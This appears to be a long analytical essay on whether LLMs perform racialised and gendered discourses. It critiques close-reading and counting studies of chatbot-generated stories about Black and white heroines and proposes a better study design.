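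Lakel does offer hypotheses. The abstract promises five and the article sets out four:

| What LLM use affects | What Lakel expects |
|---|---|
| Public writing | Genres, positions and arguments become more alike as more people use LLMs |
| Establishing the truth | Measurable effects, which vary with how much and how people use LLMs |
| Science | Faster progress on well-defined problems, possibly at the expense of new directions |
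| Cultural norms | An advantage for the discourses that dominate the training text |

The hypothesis about public writing is wrong if newspapers that rely heavily on LLMs stay as varied as those that don't. The hypothesis about truth predicts only that researchers will measure some effect, so almost any result would satisfy it. The hypothesis about norms is the closest to what Bonil and colleagues claim, but testing it requires knowing which discourses dominate the training text. Lakel sensibly suggests starting with models whose developers publish their data.

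Even if all four were true, they wouldn't show that an LLM performs anything. Lakel calls the models, together with their search tools and stored instructions, "Artificial Discursive Agents", and defines an agent by what it demonstrably does. But a popular template for job adverts could also make them more alike and favour the dominant way of describing a good employee, and few people would call the template an agent.

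### Signs that need no speaker

Leif Weatherby, who teaches German at New York University, rejects the assumption that language needs a speaker. His book *Language Machines* (2025) revives the structuralism of the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, for whom a sign's value comes from how it differs from other signs. Saussure's example was the French "mouton", which covers both the animal and the meat. English "sheep" has a narrower value because "mutton" exists beside it. In an interview with Manley, Weatherby says that on this view the whole system comes before reference or intention. A user who prompts an LLM draws a sample from a compressed version of that system.

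The philosophy blog deontologistics, in *Computation and its Connotations*, gives the best short evidence for this. It concerns Word2Vec, one of the older programs that gave each word a single embedding. The numbers meant nothing individually, but the differences between them did, so that

king − man + woman ≈ queen

Two networks that start from different random numbers but learn from the same texts tend to arrive at the same relative values for words. So Word2Vec learned part of what "queen" means from the word's relations to other words, although no speaker behind the model meant anything by it.

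Weatherby concludes that LLMs produce real language and that the critics' phrase "synthetic text" makes no sense, because all text is synthetic. He accuses the critics of "remainder humanism", the habit of defining humans by whatever they still do better or more truly than machines. He says Bender has retreated to the position that the speaker's intent is the essence of language. "Retreated" is unfair, because the 2020 definition already included intent.

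Weatherby's evidence is that nobody can reliably tell LLM output from human writing. This gives him a strong case that the output is English, because whether a sentence is English depends on its form, just as a music box plays the same tune if it gets the notes right. The evidence doesn't settle whether someone has promised or testified. That question is more like whether a banknote is money, which depends on whether the right bank issued it, even if nobody can tell it from a real one.

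Weatherby's account of ideology comes closer to the discourse claim. He proposes a range with poetry at one end, where writers look for unusual combinations of words, and ideology at the other, where language takes the path of least resistance. An LLM can display that path, for instance by showing that "vaxx" appears together with "sheeple", "experts" and "research". Jacobin's *ChatGPT Is an Ideology Machine* had argued similarly in 2023 that these systems make ideology visible, and do so quantitatively. On this account, Amara's ancestors would be the easiest continuation available. But an instrument that displays ideology need not spread it, and Weatherby's argument about signs gives no reason to think the LLM does more than display it.

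Kirschenbaum (2025), in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*, admires Weatherby's book but points out that it ignores aphasia and other speech disorders. People with aphasia may know what they want to say but fail to find the words, which is direct evidence about how far language can be separated from thought. Kirschenbaum adds that Weatherby seems to assume Indo-European languages and takes examples only from English and German. This seriously limits a theory of language in general, but it matters less for the stories about Ana and Amara, which are in Portuguese and English.

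The main objection in the review on deontologistics is that Weatherby neglects inference. Understanding "red" includes knowing that whatever is red is coloured and is not green. A parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red!" at red objects may be reliable, but it asserts nothing because it can't give or ask for reasons. LLMs do better because they can spell out what follows from "red". According to the review, however, they learn what a word implies and what it merely connotes in the same way, without separating the two. "Strange" and "queer" can support the same conclusions in a sentence but have very different associations.

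This criticism of Weatherby helps Bonil and colleagues' case. "She is Black" does not imply "her ancestors gave her strength", but in many texts the first connotes the second. A system that treats connotations like implications could move from one to the other as though it followed logically. In Amara's story, her courage and the feeling that her grandmother is beside her appear in the same sentence. The reviewer suspects that newer "reasoning" models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, have begun to separate connotation from implication. That may improve their proofs, but it is less likely to change their fiction, because a short story doesn't have to be logically valid.

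### Meaning that readers supply

Literary critics had dispensed with the author long before chatbots existed. Duman, van Heerden and Bas (2026) collect their arguments in *The question of AI authorship*. The Italian novelist Italo Calvino said in a 1967 lecture that writers were already writing machines and that a mechanical device could replace him. Roland Barthes held that giving a text an author limits it. Umberto Eco described the work of art as open, with each reader completing it from a particular point of view. Duman and colleagues suggest that generated texts may be even more open than human ones, since no consciousness produced them and readers have to provide the coherence.

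This explains how a text can have meaning that no speaker intended, a point on which Barthes, Bender and Bonil agree. Readers also seem able to find meaning in a text without knowing whether it had a speaker. In a 2017 study cited by Duman and colleagues, half of the judges failed to recognise work by Dickinson, Dryden, Tennyson and Shakespeare as written by humans.

Readers don't supply all the meaning of an LLM's story, however, because the text limits how they can interpret it. A reader can find Eliza brave or selfish for moving to the sea, but will have trouble finding an enslaved grandmother in her story. If readers supplied all the meaning, as they do when they see a face in a cloud, they alone would be responsible for the meaning of Amara's story. But the LLM contributes these limits, which, unlike the cloud's shape, come from earlier texts.

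Duman and colleagues' argument also depends on readers behaving differently from how Bonil and colleagues expect. An open work gains from being read from many perspectives, whereas Bonil and colleagues think the repeated plots narrow interpretation until one reading seems natural. These can't both be true of the same story and the same readers. Bonil and colleagues accept that different analysts may read their stories differently, and rely on discussion within the research team to keep the readings plausible. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary readers converge on one reading.

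Discourse analysts who welcome the death of the author face a further difficulty. Foucault ended a famous lecture on authorship by asking what difference it makes who is speaking, and D'Amato reports that Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel applied the question to ChatGPT in 2023. It makes a lot of difference to discourse analysis, because analysts need to know the speaker's position, though not their personality. Gillings and colleagues imagine a study of how newspapers portray poverty. The analyst would want to know each newspaper's politics, whether an item is a report or an editorial, and perhaps who owns the newspaper. LLM output lacks this information, and Gillings and colleagues conclude that the concept of authorship no longer makes sense for it. That goes a little too far, because we usually know which company made the model and can often find out what the user asked for.

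### The speech-act objection

In February 2023 the equity, diversity and inclusion office at Vanderbilt University sent a message about a shooting at Michigan State University, urging everyone to come together and care for one another. The office credited ChatGPT with the first draft in a footnote, and apologised the next day after an outcry. Jacobin describes the message as boilerplate, so an administrator might well have written much the same words, but the outcry makes sense if a condolence has to come from someone who is sorry.

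A philosopher of language can turn this into a general objection. Asserting, promising and condoling all commit the speaker to something. Someone who asserts that a court is corrupt can expect a demand for evidence, and loses credibility if there isn't any. An LLM has no credibility of its own to lose. A user may talk a chatbot into withdrawing a sentence, but, as Weatherby mentions in the interview with Manley, the models do not train during their conversations, so the next user may well get the same sentence. (Some chatbots save notes about a user, but these don't affect anyone else.) Without intention, commitment or accountability, there is no act, so if performing a discourse consists of acts, LLMs don't perform discourses.

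Philosophers disagree about what accountability requires. In D'Amato's survey, Coeckelbergh requires that an agent can explain itself to the people it affects, while others require consciousness, or a history of acquiring its values authentically rather than through engineering. A chatbot can generate an explanation on request, so it might pass a weak version of Coeckelbergh's test. It would fail the history requirement because engineers gave it whatever values it has.

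Some Brazilian researchers reach a similar conclusion through the work of the Russian theorist Mikhail Bakhtin, who held that to speak is to answer other people and to be answerable to them. *Dialog-IA* argues that a responsible act comes from an evaluative position that one person holds at one place and time and cannot hand over to anyone else. In *Monologismo Algorítmico e Dialogismo Simulado*, Duque-Pereira and Moura (2025) call a chatbot's side of a conversation "algorithmic monologism", a simulated dialogue. This is close to what Bonil and colleagues mean when they deny that LLMs have alterity.

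#### Whether the company speaks

One reply is that the missing authority belongs to whoever deploys the model. Vanderbilt's office sent the message, so the condolence and the apology were both the office's acts. Publishers reason in the same way. COPE, which advises journals on ethics, said in 2023 that a language model cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for the work. The person who signs takes on the responsibility, but a court or tribunal can also assign it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares for bereaved travellers, although the airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

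The reply works well when an organisation adopts the words or offers them as its own information. It may also cover the line about trusting the judiciary, if OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to defend institutions, much as a newspaper's owner may shape its editorials. It works badly for Amara's story, which nobody at OpenAI read or approved. The company may bear some responsibility for what its product does, but that does not make it the story's author.

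Companies do act on their users in another way. In *Toward a Critical Theory of Active Language*, Goodlad complains that one of the world's richest corporations has set out to "interpellate" her as a user of generative AI, using Althusser's term for addressing someone in a way that puts them in a role. If she is right, the company addresses her through the product regardless of what text it generates, so her example is not evidence about the race or gender of anyone in a story.

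#### Whether discourse ever needed an intention

The other reply is that the objection assumes meaning comes from a speaker's intention, a theory that discourse analysts never accepted. For Pêcheux, the Vanderbilt administrator who writes that the community should come together would also be repeating a formula. If the analysts are right, an LLM's lack of intentions does not rule out its performing a discourse.

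This removes the need for intention but not for a speaker. According to *Language, Subject, Enunciation, Discourse*, Pêcheux and Catherine Fuchs held that discursive processes take place in subjects but do not originate in them. Of the three things Bonil and colleagues find missing from LLMs, intention is therefore the one their theory can most easily do without. If LLMs lack a position, however, the claim that they perform discourses would fail, because in that theory position determines meaning.

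Bonil and colleagues need to distinguish occupying a position from producing text that bears the marks of one. They draw this distinction when they write that the models do not position themselves but that their outputs carry ideological marks. The administrator occupies a position, in that colleagues can challenge her and she can lose her job over what she writes. ChatGPT's sentence about the defenders of democracy bears the marks of a position, although nobody in particular took up that position in the conversation. Bonil and colleagues' word "simulate" therefore suits the speaker better than the text, because a generated story is a real story that a child can read.

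The rest of the objection is about acts. Performing in Butler's sense doesn't require intention, but it does require someone to act, and with LLMs the users do. Bonil and colleagues began their research because schoolchildren were using chatbots uncritically. A teacher who asks for a story about a Black woman and reads Amara's to the class repeats, with a teacher's authority, what Black women are supposed to be. But she didn't choose the grandmother, and if she had written the story herself, she might have made Amara a bored dentist. So the teacher performs the discourse, though the LLM affects which one she performs. "LLMs perform discourses" withstands the speech-act objection as shorthand for this, but not as a description of the program alone.

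## Close readings of generated stories

Bonil and colleagues got the idea for their study from schoolwork. Short stories were then on the curriculum, so they asked ChatGPT to write one about a bank robbery, and afterwards asked what the characters might look like. ChatGPT described three men with dark or tanned skin and a light-skinned woman, whose appearance would "contrast with criminal activity". The problem with that remark is obvious without a theory of discourse. The stories the team collected next contain little that is so blatant, so the argument that they reproduce racialised and gendered meanings depends on the quality of the interpretation.

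### Eighty-two stories

The team prompted the models for a short story about a Black woman or a white woman, in Portuguese or English. They collected 48 stories in Portuguese and 34 in English. Of these 82 stories, 38 came from OpenAI's GPT models, 30 from Sabiá and 14 from Meta's LLaMA. The team used the public chat websites, as a pupil would, so they could not see or change settings such as temperature. They had expected the freedom of fiction to allow for varied heroines, but the results contradicted this hypothesis.

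Bonil and colleagues give two different lists of the models they used. In the introduction they count three versions of Sabiá, two of LLaMA and two of ChatGPT. In a footnote they list two of Sabiá, two of LLaMA and three of GPT, one of them GPT-4o with Canvas, an editing window beside the chat. One excerpt labelled Sabiá-3 dates from August 2024, four months before the version of Sabiá-3 in the footnote, so the third Sabiá may be an earlier release. The discrepancy matters mainly to someone trying to repeat the study. The dated excerpts run from May to December 2024, and Bonil and colleagues warn that later models may behave differently. They do not report how many of the 82 heroines were Black, or how many stories contained each theme, which is a more serious gap.

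One analyst worked through the stories in five steps, which the team calls layers:

1. Read every story and note first impressions.
2. Extract passages that seem to carry a theme, called discursive sequences. One is the title of a ChatGPT conversation, "Mulher Negra Inspira Esperança" (Black Woman Inspires Hope).
3. Compare the passages across stories, models and languages.
4. Settle on reference sequences that represent the recurring themes. There are five, including the sentence about Ana's ancestors.
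5. Explain each theme through the history and power relations it recalls.

The linguists and computer scientists on the team then discussed the analyst's interpretations. These discussions could expose far-fetched readings but were less likely to reveal passages the analyst had left out. In the second step, the analyst picked passages that fit themes noticed in the first, so a story about a Black woman who buys a boat for fun could be excluded before the comparison began.

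### Whom the heroines act for

The analysis found three themes in the stories about Black women and two in those about white women:

| Heroine | Theme | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Ancestry | Amara feels her grandmother beside her at every step |
| Black | Inspiration | Yara's capoeira, an Afro-Brazilian martial art, leaves a legacy in Salvador |
| Black | Resilience | Ana faces white attackers with her head held high |
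| White | Self-discovery and new beginning | Emily leaves her office job, studies art and sells paintings |
| White | Belonging | Emma feels that she belongs to a place and to herself |

Bonil and colleagues conclude that white heroines get more variety and more freedom, but their evidence for variety is weak. By their own account, in a common plot for white women, a tired professional leaves the busy city for a historic town, the countryside or an artist's life. This is as much a stock plot as any story about a wise grandmother. They even use Eliza's closing lines as an example of both of their themes for white women. The Black heroines include a teacher and a tailor as well as Yara.

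The evidence for freedom is better. In one of GPT-4o's English stories, Amina leaves her fishing village at eighteen, works long hours as a tailor in Lagos, and returns to her grandmother's porch more than ten years later. Emily also gives up one life for another, but she does so because she wants to do something that makes her happy. Amina wants to make something of herself and to show her younger cousins and the girls in her village that the world has room for their ambitions. A program that searched for career changes would class the two characters together despite their different motives.

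Unlike Emily's, Amina's new beginning has to benefit other people. If that difference is typical, it gives the word "hierarchical" some meaning, because a heroine who is free to please herself has a choice that a role model lacks. That inequality would remain even if each group had the same number of plots.

### The move to Africa

Changing the language affected the settings more than the plots. In English, GPT-4o often placed Black women in Africa, particularly on the coast or in Nigeria, and gave them African names. The Portuguese stories tended not to connect them to Africa so explicitly. Sabiá, which Maritaca tuned on Portuguese text, put more of Brazil into its stories in both languages. LLaMA kept the same plot structure in both languages, though it sometimes answered a Portuguese prompt in English.

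Bonil and colleagues leave these differences to future work, but the differences complicate the theme of ancestry, which the team links to the need to reconnect with cultures that slavery broke apart. That explanation fits Ana, whose ancestors were enslaved. Amina, however, returns to a village that she left as a teenager, and the published excerpts from her story do not mention slavery. Grouping both women under "ancestry" comes close to the content analysis that Pêcheux criticised, because it assumes that a grandmother means the same thing in Nigeria as in Brazil.

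The African settings also imply, at least to British and American readers, that being Black means coming from somewhere else. The English prompt asked only for a Black woman, who could have come from Birmingham or Atlanta, but the model repeatedly placed her in Nigeria.

### "Their racial superiority"

The hardest passage to judge is from a Portuguese story by Sabiá-2. A group of white people surround Ana on her way home from work, insult her and throw stones, "believing that their racial superiority gave them the right" to be violent and disrespectful. Bonil and colleagues say the sentence supports the false idea of racial superiority. They would expect a socially responsible model to add a word such as "supposedly".

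An obvious reply is that the sentence only reports what the attackers believe. The narrator has just called them arrogant and prejudiced, and can report their belief without sharing it. For example, "Leo left out a biscuit, believing that his dragon would be hungry" does not imply that the dragon exists.

Pêcheux's idea of the preconstructed, the content that a sentence takes for granted, makes the complaint more precise. Compare these versions:

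- They believed that they were racially superior and that this gave them the right to attack her.
- They believed that their racial superiority gave them the right to attack her.

The first version explicitly presents the attackers' superiority as one of their beliefs, so the reply "They were wrong" can deny both the superiority and the right to attack. The second version, which is closer to what Sabiá-2 wrote, puts the superiority in a noun phrase and states only the belief that it gave them that right. "They were wrong" may then deny only the right, as if the attackers really were superior but had no right to attack. The Portuguese, "sua superioridade racial lhes dava o direito", works the same way.

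Readers must still decide who takes the superiority for granted. They treat the dragon as Leo's belief because they know that dragons don't exist. But if they read "She went to the front, believing that her season ticket gave her the right", they will conclude that she had a season ticket. The grammar is the same, so readers have to rely on what they already think. Readers who regard racial superiority as a fiction will treat it as the attackers' belief, but nothing in the phrase contradicts readers who believe in it.

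"Supports" is therefore too strong. The narrator condemns the attackers but does not challenge the idea behind the attack. This is a weakness in a story for schoolchildren, though a smaller one than the team alleges, and adding "supposed" would fix it. But a general rule that narrators must challenge such ideas would spoil much anti-racist fiction, where a writer may leave a racist's assumptions without comment to show how ordinary they seem to the racist.

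The scene is better evidence for the theme of resilience. Ana has a job and a journey home, but their purpose in the story is to bring her to people who throw stones, so that she can respond with pride.

### Asking a model to find its own bias

Bonil and colleagues also asked the models whether a generated text contained bias, then told them to rewrite it without the bias. In Amina's story, GPT-4o with Canvas flagged the word "Atlantic", from a description of the breeze on her grandmother's porch, on the grounds that readers unfamiliar with the Atlantic coast might find the story harder to relate to. It also flagged the contrast between the "bustling city" and the village's "dusty roads" as possibly implying that cities are superior. It changed this passage, then flagged the new version because describing a future as "beyond reach from her small village" might reflect badly on rural life.

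The team concludes that the models treat almost any specific detail as a possible bias, and that their revisions mostly paraphrase or delete. The published excerpts support this more strongly than the team's discussion suggests. In revising one passage, the model removed "bustling", the dusty roads and the name of Lagos, and replaced a phrase about stitching together other people's dreams with one about making garments. It did not change the sentence about showing the girls in the village that there was room for their ambitions, although the team uses that sentence to illustrate the discourse of inspiration. Removing local detail while keeping the role model is much what Pêcheux's theory would predict.

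The test was unfair in one respect. The prompts were about bias in a single text, but the bias the team had found lies in the difference between stories about Black women and stories about white women. A human reader who knew only Amina's story could not have found it either. It would be fairer to give a model ten stories of each kind and ask how they differ.

*The African Woman is Rhythmic and Soulful* (Lim and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) gives some reason to expect a better result from that. Lim and Pérez-Ortiz asked GPT-4 to assign words about family and careers to either "Rebecca" or "John". In nine of ten trials, it gave Rebecca all the family words and John all the career words. When they asked why, it described its choices as conventional and somewhat stereotypical, and when they repeated the task with another couple, it gave each name a mix of both kinds of words. The whole pattern was visible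 in one list, which is not true of Amina's story.

Models' explanations of bias can also change the stories that follow. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) describes a method that uses these explanations, and finds that words like "implemented", "optimized" and "led" were prevalent in the resulting stories. That may be an improvement, but a story could have Amina lead a company and still make helping the girls in her village her motive.

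### Names in place of racial labels

McKenna and Tshuma avoided racial labels in their story prompts. Between September 2025 and February 2026 they gave 112 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. Of these, 96 combined one of twelve names with one of two story openings, and the other 16 were questions about economic development. The character got out of bed in one opening, and in the other collected a matric certificate (South Africa's school-leaving qualification) and couldn't wait to tell the family.

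Characters with Black African names tended to live in townships or on the edge of a city, worry about money, and have families who had made sacrifices for them. ChatGPT's Mthokozisi Sithole straightens his sheets the way his grandmother taught him, carries a notebook with a business idea and half-written poems in it, and whispers encouragement to himself in isiZulu. Whatever the family's race, fathers were stoic and smelled of engine oil, while mothers cried and hugged people. In stories about young Black men, the father was often dead or missing. McKenna and Tshuma do not say how often this occurred, though it would be easy to check in the full set of stories.

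McKenna and Tshuma's main contrast has a flaw that they don't mention. They introduce the stories about Nompilo and Schalk as completions of the same opening. But Schalk's quoted plans are to celebrate with his family tonight, thank his teachers tomorrow and start his first year in February, which fits the certificate opening much better. Mthokozisi, with his sheets, is evidently getting up in the morning, and Grok's Nompilo, who listens to a rooster, seems to be too. People who have just passed their final exams have more reason to make plans than people who have just woken up, so some of the difference that the paper attributes to race may come from the opening.

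#### What else the names bring in

Eight of the twelve names include a surname; Schalk, Jacobus, Jean and Melukuthula do not. A surname can suggest a country as well as a race. In one story Nompilo Tshuma wants to escape the "chaos" of Harare, the capital of Zimbabwe, possibly because the model associates the surname Tshuma with Zimbabwe. The clearly white male names are all Afrikaans, and no name on the list clearly belongs to a white woman. The best available comparison for race is between Mthokozisi Sithole and Hennie van Wyk, two men with surnames, but the article quotes nothing from Hennie's stories.

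Two of the names belong to the researchers, both published academics, so the models' training text may contain something about them. Information about the user can also affect the stories. ChatGPT first put "Sioux McKenna" in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park, where she puzzled over a mysterious man. When McKenna logged in as herself, the character became a higher education researcher in Makhanda, drinking rooibos tea and thinking about a seminar.

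Apart from this case, McKenna and Tshuma used free versions and several devices to reduce personalisation. The case is a good reason to keep researchers' names out of prompts. It also suggests that a model can quickly drop a stock plot when it has specific information to use, although one pair of stories is too few to tell how often that happens.

The 16 answers about development need less interpretation. None mentioned the theory, associated with the Guyanese historian Walter Rodney, that colonial extraction caused underdevelopment. One cited Dambisa Moyo's *Dead Aid*, which attacks the aid system, but only to note that a debate exists. Discourse analysts care about what a text leaves out, and anyone with the answers can check these omissions. But short answers have to leave out a lot, so a researcher would also need to know which theories the same chatbots mention when people ask about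 Europe.

### When the prompt already contains the answer

An early critical discourse analysis of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, illustrates how much a prompt can contribute to a model's output. The researchers gave the model 56 unfinished passages, once each. One stated that intelligence differs from person to person and offered white people as an example. GPT-3 completed it with the claim that white people have a more developed cognitive system than Black people. None of the excerpts from the 2024 stories endorses racism so openly. But the prompt set up a ranking, and the researchers acknowledged that such wording probably encouraged hierarchies. They also concluded that GPT-3 exacerbates existing biases, although they had not compared its completions with human writing.

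Bonil's prompt names a race, though it does not ask for a ranking. Gillespie (2024), in *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, uses the linguistic idea of markedness to explain why that matters. People say "gay wedding" but not "straight wedding", because "wedding" alone suggests the more common kind. "A white woman" is similarly marked, since a user can often get a story about a white woman without mentioning race. The label may have affected Clara, a white heroine generated by Sabiá-2, who reflects that everyone has a story regardless of the colour of their skin.

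The comparison does not include the prompt "Write a short story about a woman". If that prompt also produced a story like Eliza's, set in a town by the sea, then hers would be the default, and race would affect the story only when the heroine was Black. If it produced a different kind of story, then the word "white" would be shaping Eliza's story too.

Gillespie left identity unspecified in most of his prompts. In spring 2023 he ran five prompts up to 50 times each on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and two modes of Microsoft's Bing, and he and his assistants coded the 954 responses by hand. One prompt asked for a story in which two people meet, fall in love and live happily ever after. Of 198 responses, one was clearly about a queer couple. The prompt did not mention anyone's gender, so the user cannot be blamed for that result. Gillespie also compares judging a chatbot by a single answer to declaring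 an engine safe after driving it once around the track. This objection applies to McKenna and Tshuma's study, which used one story for each combination of name, opening and chatbot.

Naming a group in a prompt may be enough to produce a stock plot. When Lim and Pérez-Ortiz added "Chinese" to a request for a story about a girl, GPT-4 wrote about dynasties, dragons and traditional paintings. Bonil's team cites a study by Fitzsimons, Gerber and Long of LLM-written college admission essays, in which the essays for trans and non-binary applicants tended to be stories of suffering and struggle. If models write about struggle whenever a prompt names a group that faces discrimination, then the theme of resilience is less specific to Black women than it appears. The models would still be attaching a meaning to a social category, but the history of race alone would not explain it.

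### Compared with which people?

Neither Bonil's team nor McKenna and Tshuma asked people to write stories from the same prompts. They can show that LLMs repeat racialised meanings without a human comparison, but Bonil and colleagues need one to support their conclusion that LLMs "amplify" biases. If novelists give Black heroines grandmothers as often as a model does, the model is repeating the pattern without amplifying it.

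The available comparisons of gender bias point in different directions. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz, 2024) paired stories by Reddit users with stories GPT-3.5 wrote from the same prompts, more than 97,000 of them. It found much the same bias in this older model as in the human writers. Both portrayed female protagonists as more positive and less in control than male ones, and wrote more about their looks and less about their intellect.

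*Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) compares how six models and 1,327 people continued a story about a talking animal whose gender the prompt left open. The animal was male in about 40 per cent of both the models' and the people's stories, but female in 13 per cent of the people's stories and 2 per cent of the models' stories overall. Without the human stories, a critic might have focused on the number of males, where the models were no worse than people. The participants were readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism outlet, and other groups may write differently.

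Comparison with human-written stories can also show which features are typical of LLM fiction in general. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) finds that LLM-generated characters change more than human-written ones, are more often symbolic and more often reach a definite conclusion. Yara's inspiring legacy and Eliza's new beginning both fit this description, so their uplifting endings may be typical of LLM fiction. That would still leave unexplained why Yara's uplift comes from her place among countless Black women while Eliza's comes from herself.

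### Whether a reading can be wrong

Sceptics can object that an analyst could find a stereotype in any story. The analyst could read Ana as a stereotype of the strong Black woman if she is resilient and as a victim if she breaks down, and could say that a story erases her race if it never mentions it.

The published readings are sometimes open to this objection. McKenna and Tshuma list Jo-Anne Mitchell as a racially ambiguous name. Because the stories about her are warm and hopeful, they tentatively infer that the chatbots took her for white, then use the stories as further evidence that white characters get hopeful lives. If the stories had been about poverty, the same reasoning would have led them to infer that the chatbots took her for Black, and they would have reached the same conclusion.

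Eleanor, one of Bonil's white heroines, presents a similar problem. She finds a letter about her grandmother's hidden love and promises to remember it. The team says that white women's links to the past are individual and "genetic", without a shared history. Eleanor, who inherits a secret, does differ from Amara, who speaks for generations. But nothing in the excerpt is genetic, and because the team did not say in advance what would count as ancestry, a grandmother can count as evidence for the theme in one story without counting against it in another.

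Bonil and colleagues have a good answer to the general objection. They criticise how regularly the plots recur, and say they do not wish to disqualify stories of empowerment. On this view, a single story is harmless whether Ana is resilient or gives up. The claim would be false if Black heroines' lives were as varied as those of white heroines. However, this makes it a claim about frequency, which a reading of selected passages cannot settle.

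The team also defends interpretive research on principle. They cite Joseph Maxwell, who argued in 1992 that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from data rather than to the method. They also cite the linguist Jack Grieve, who argued that a failure to replicate a result in linguistics may reflect real variation in the social world.

Maxwell's point is right about a passage like the one on racial superiority. Generating more stories would not show what that passage takes for granted, and we can judge an argument about its grammar without statistics. But the team also writes that ancestry appears in "almost all" the stories about Black women and that these women are "rarely" allowed to start over. These are claims about frequency, so readers are entitled to the numbers. In the August 2025 version of the article, the team promised to release the stories once a journal accepted it.

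Grieve's argument applies less well to LLMs than to people. A researcher cannot recreate the conditions of last year's interviews in a village, but can send the same prompt to the same version of a model a thousand times, as long as the company keeps that version available. If the themes vary between runs, that variation is itself a result. A team that knows which prompt produced each story may also share an expectation, and discussion may not remove it.

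McKenna and Tshuma make a more modest defence. They describe themselves as two women academics in South Africa, one white and one Black, say that this affects what they notice, and do not claim a "view from nowhere". However, their conclusion that the biases are "neither random nor trivial" goes beyond what a small exploratory study can show.

### A study that could answer both sides

A better study would combine close reading with more controlled prompts and a human comparison. It would request separate stories about a woman of unstated race, a white woman and a Black woman. In a separate test, it would use names that match in gender, country and apparent class. The researchers would run each prompt many times from fresh accounts, use the same opening for every comparison, and give the same prompts to human writers, including Black women. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), for example, already uses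 parts of this design, combining matched requests for a daughter's or a son's bedtime story with human evaluation.

Before reading the stories, the researchers would define each theme in writing and state which result would count against their claim. They might predict that Black heroines act on behalf of a family or community more often than white heroines do, and agree to drop the claim if both did so equally often. Several readers would then judge copies of the stories with names and racial words removed, without knowing the prompts. Some stories would still reveal the heroine's race, for instance by mentioning enslaved ancestors, so the readers should also guess it. The researchers could then check whether the difference held in the stories where the readers guessed wrong.

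If the readers disagreed about a story, that would be worth reporting, since Bonil's team expects disagreement. Close reading would also be useful before any counting. A program can easily find pronouns, but someone had to notice that Amina went to Lagos partly for the girls in her village before anyone could count how often such motives appear.

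## Counts and matched prompts

If a prompt has one character help another, a program can count which characters get which role without recognising a motive like Amina's. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, did this with 500,000 very short stories. A typical prompt asked for a story about "an American star student who mentors a struggling student in science class". None of the prompts mentioned race or gender, so it is hard to object that the user brought the subject up, as one can with Bonil and colleagues.

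The team ran 100 prompts 1,000 times each on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, all current in the autumn of 2023. Half the prompts paired a helper with someone who needed help, at school, at work or in a personal relationship. The other half had no such imbalance, such as a prompt about a student who excels in science. *Nature Communications* published the study in 2026, long after newer models had replaced all five.

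### Who gets to be the star student

A program can find a character's name, but inferring a race from that name takes another step. For this, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, an earlier version of the study, used the records of 27 million Florida voters, who state their own race. They divided each first name among races in the same proportions as the voters who have it. About 72 per cent of voters called Maria are Hispanic or Latino, so each Maria in a story adds 0.72 to the Latino count and 0.28 to the others. This avoids forcing a name like Joy into one group, but it also means that a fictional Sarah counts as mostly white even if nothing in her story suggests a race.

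The measure of omission is a representation ratio, which the team calculated from the stories without a helper:

R_rep = (group's share of characters) / (group's share of the US population)

White characters had median ratios of 1.25 in the school stories and 1.34 in the work stories. Middle Eastern and North African characters had a ratio of 0.22 in the work stories, so they appeared about a fifth as often as expected from their numbers. Women were slightly over-represented, at 1.07, while characters with non-binary pronouns had a ratio of 0.10.

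For the stories with a helper, the team used a subordination ratio:

R_sub = (group's share of those who need help) / (group's share of helpers)

A ratio above 1 means that the group needs help more often than it gives it. The same calculation works for a single name. These are the counts from the school stories, for all five models together:

| Name | Star student | Struggling student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
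| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.5 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.6 |
| Jamal | 40 | 211 | 5 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Amari | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |

Language lessons alone cannot account for Maria's figure of 13,580. Each school subject produced only 5,000 stories with a star and a struggling student, so the English and foreign-language stories could contribute at most 10,000, even if every struggling student in them were called Maria. In one such story by Claude 2.0, she has just moved from Mexico and gets help from John with Spanish, her native language.

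The study's best-known figures, which say some groups are "hundreds to thousands of times" more likely to appear as subordinates, are less reliable. They come from names that belong overwhelmingly to one group and almost never appear as helpers. Claude 2.0 cast Juan as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once, so a second star would have halved the ratio. When the team counted every name in proportion, the ratios were much lower, such as 7.7 for Asian men at school and 3.75 for Asian women at work. The direction of these results is clear, but the difference between a ratio of 200 and one of 1,000 is not very meaningful.

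The results do not all point the same way. White women were four times as likely to be the star student as the struggling one, and Asian women were also stars more often than not. Men tended to dominate at work. Amari, a mostly Black name, was nearly always a star, but only because PaLM 2 kept reusing it. These counts do not fit a single ranking with women below men. The pattern for race is much more regular, with white names the most reliably cast as the helper.

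The count supports the close readings only in part, because nobody counted ancestors, inspiration or resilience. In some ways the stories are opposites. Bonil and colleagues' Black heroines help other people, whereas in a typical work story a social worker called Sara rescues Jamal, a jobless father of three, and tells him, "Helping people is my calling". One can connect the two by noticing that Jamal is there to show Sara's goodness and that Amina succeeds partly for the girls in her village, but a count of names can neither confirm nor rule out that interpretation.

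### The word "American"

All of these prompts called the helper "American" and left the other character's nationality open. Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, returned to the same 500,000 stories to count nationalities. Characters with a nationality other than American needed help 8,919 times and gave it 145 times, a ratio of 61.5. The prompts' wording could have tilted this result, because it left little room for a foreign helper. Most of the exceptions were Americans of foreign descent, such as Claire, who learned to make ravioli from her Italian grandmother.

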